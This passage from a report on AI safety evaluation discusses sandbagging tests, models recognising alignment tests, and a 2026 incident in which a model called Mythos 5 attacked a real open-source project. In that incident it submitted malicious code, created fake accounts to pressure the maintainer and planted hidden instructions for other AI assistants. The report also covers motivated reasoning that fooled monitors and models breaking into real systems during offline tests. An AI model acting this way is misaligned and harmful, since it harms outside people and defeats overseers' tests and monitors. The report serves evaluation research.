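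The review looks harsher than it is, partly because the reviewers applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used the case for one or meant it as research. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, and treated a single sufficiently strong objection to the tests as enough. Reviewers who work this way would probably find gaps in almost any current safety case, so finding some is weak evidence against this one. Their specific findings, such as the nine similar tests, are stronger evidence because anyone can check them.

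Google has since addressed part of this criticism. It considers sandbagging in its report on Gemini 4 Argon, and its policy on written reasoning preserves a source of evidence besides the model's actions.

### When a developer reports several kinds of evidence

Besides behavioural tests, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview draws on patterns of use, experience with earlier models, checks on the training data and environments, and assessments of abilities such as keeping secrets and reasoning without writing the reasoning down. It also considers whether training could have contaminated this evidence. This comes closer to the mixture that Barrett and colleagues want, though each kind of evidence still needs its own justification. For example, experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the new model resembles them.

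A long list can also make the evidence look more complete than it is. In a revision three days after publication, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it had red-teamed only one key component of its monitoring system.

Different kinds of evidence are most useful when one complicates the interpretation of another. In a sandbagging test of GPT-5.5, the evaluation group Apollo Research led the model to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove the tested ability or block the model's release. The model still answered between 99.6% and 100% of the questions correctly. But OpenAI reports that the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of these samples, and in none from a comparison condition. OpenAI kept the reassuring result but warned readers against making too much of it.

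That seems right, because the doubt affects only part of the result. The correct answers show that GPT-5.5 had the ability, whatever it suspected, but they are weaker evidence that it would not hide an ability when it suspected nothing.

Reading a model's reasoning can raise doubts about its test results, but it can't settle how the model would have behaved if it hadn't suspected a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test. The institute concludes that testing before release is still necessary but should no longer be the main safeguard, and that developers should rely more on staged release and live monitoring.

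### An attack on a real software project

In a July 2026 exercise, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as was its usual practice at the time, and had switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

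In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, an attack on a target through software it depends on. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The maintainers did not accept the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

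UK AISI discovered the attack through ordinary security monitoring, not through an alignment evaluation. The monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then reviewed what the agent had been doing and found the malicious code, although the exercise had not been designed to measure such behaviour.

Finding out why the model had done it was harder. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI did not yet know to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario. The main fault would lie with the test if the model had reasonably assumed the maintainer was part of the exercise, but with the model if it had good reason to think the maintainer was real.

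### What the model did and what it said when asked

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations for AISI by replaying the incident. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the responses to its commands so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

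Once there were about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%, but even 4% is alarming when attacks are explicitly prohibited.

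An evaluator who had only asked questions would have correctly concluded that Mythos 5 understood the limits of its task, but would have missed that it carried out the attacks anyway. The model's actions should clearly outweigh its answers in a judgement about what it tends to do. The questions were still useful because they made an honest mistake a much less plausible explanation for the attacks, which observation alone could not have done.

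Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did, so part of the gap may depend on how an evaluator words the question.

The model's written reasoning was a third source of evidence about the incident, but it was misleading. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Human developers who use AI assistants have such files too, so the file barely helps to distinguish an AI maintainer from a human one. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which also allowed the attack to continue. They call this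 "motivated reasoning" and suspect it was caused by training that rewards finishing tasks, though they had too little information about that training to be confident.

Such reasoning could also mislead a monitor. After a similar incident of its own, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made the attack look acceptable. A second monitor that reads the same reasoning would not help much. The alarm about Tor traffic worked because it did not depend on the model's explanation.

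### How the two investigations compare

AISI and Anthropic published their analyses on the same day in October. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic found "severe overreach and dishonesty" in Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that both organisations found it the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests.

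To see how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Attempts to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
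| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low scores have different explanations. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning, so they might attack more often where attacking is easier. The newer Claude models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. AISI therefore says it cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra's score is also uncertain because it stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated.

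eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that an Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of Mythos 5.1's simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. The 30% figure is about a hundred times AISI's 0.3%. The two assessments probably counted different actions in different scenarios, so both figures may be correct. Both suggest that the newer model is better, but only AISI's is low enough to suggest that the problem is almost solved. A developer deciding how much freedom to give Mythos 5.1 should plan for the higher figure until someone explains the difference.

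The two October investigations were not fully independent, because both teams studied the same transcripts and discussed their findings with each other. AISI ran its simulations with its own version of Petri, the automated auditing program, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 played the auditor in the 100 exercises. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review. Agreement among the three organisations would be strong evidence about what happened in July, since each can catch the others' misreadings. It would be weaker evidence about how Mythos 5 behaves elsewhere, because all three started from the same incident.

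### More evaluators or more methods

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, separates two benefits of outside assessments in its guidance. An outside group can provide what the Forum calls confirmation by rerunning or reviewing the developer's own tests, or robustness by choosing its own methods. Rerunning a test can expose coding errors, biased scoring or results that depend on a particular prompt, but it cannot reveal a danger that the test is unable to detect.

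Suppose that any one method misses 30% of dangerous models no matter who runs it. Suppose also that each organisation has a 10% chance of mishandling its whole evaluation of a dangerous model, whether through carelessness or a conflict of interest, and so finding nothing. If these failures are otherwise independent, the results are:

| Arrangement | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|
| One organisation, one method | 37.0% |
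| Two organisations, same method | 30.7% |
| Five organisations, same method | 30.0% |
| One organisation, two methods | 18.1% |
| Two organisations, a different method each | 13.7% |

With these figures, a second method helps far more than a second organisation, and even five organisations using the same method would still miss at least 30% of dangerous models. But a second organisation helps more if the method misses only 10% and each organisation has a 30% chance of mishandling the evaluation. Two organisations using the same method would then miss 18.1% of dangerous models, while one organisation using two methods would miss 30.7%. Outsiders should therefore ask for an independent rerun if they mainly distrust the developer, or a different test if they mainly distrust the method.

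Outside evaluators can use different methods only if the developer gives them enough access. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to reasoning traces since GPT-5, which allowed Apollo to examine more than GPT-5.5's clean answers. Giving evaluators close access does not guarantee that the public can check their conclusions. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's October assessment of the company's research progress.

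Governments have not yet agreed that evaluators should use several methods. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises discussions in a network of nine countries and the European Union. Its eight areas of consensus include clear objectives, repeatable methods, realistic conditions and results that non-specialists can understand. None of them covers using different kinds of method to answer the same question. The network does want evaluators to report each evaluation separately, which at least lets readers see disagreements that an average would hide.

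### Cost and release deadlines

The network left open what evaluators should prioritise when money, people and time are limited. The review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months, even though it covered only one round of comments and reran no tests. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that companies under commercial pressure will want something quicker. The Frontier Model Forum adds that few organisations can do this work and few people understand both AI testing and a field such as biosecurity. It suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, with independent methods reserved for those close to one.

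Whether another method is worth the time it takes depends heavily on what it would catch that the others missed. Suppose a model has passed every test but still has a 4% chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model would be as bad as 100 weeks of delay. A new method takes one week, catches half of the remaining dangerous models and wrongly delays 5% of safe ones by four weeks. Its expected benefit is 0.04 × 0.5 × 100 = 2 weeks, while the test and its false alarms would add an expected 1 + 0.96 × 0.05 × 4 ≈ 1.2 weeks of delay, so the developer should run it. If it shared most of the earlier tests' blind spots and caught only a tenth of the remaining dangerous models, the benefit would fall to 0.4 weeks and the developer should skip it. Under a deadline, developers can therefore have good reason to drop a redundant benchmark while keeping the only test with different blind spots.

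Testing can also be dangerous, as the July attack showed. eWeek reports that Anthropic afterwards paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring, and that it withheld Mythos 5.1 from British testing before release. Safer test environments are a better long-term answer than fewer outside tests, but they take time to build.

In another set of incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline, and Anthropic initially missed one of these incidents because it searched in haste. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose the problem quickly, so it used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, but the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff discovered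 that set only while gathering material for METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The scan removed 98% of the transcripts before Claude's review, which made a far wider search practical. But Claude could not catch incidents that the scan missed, and Anthropic was relying on one Claude model to recognise misconduct by others.
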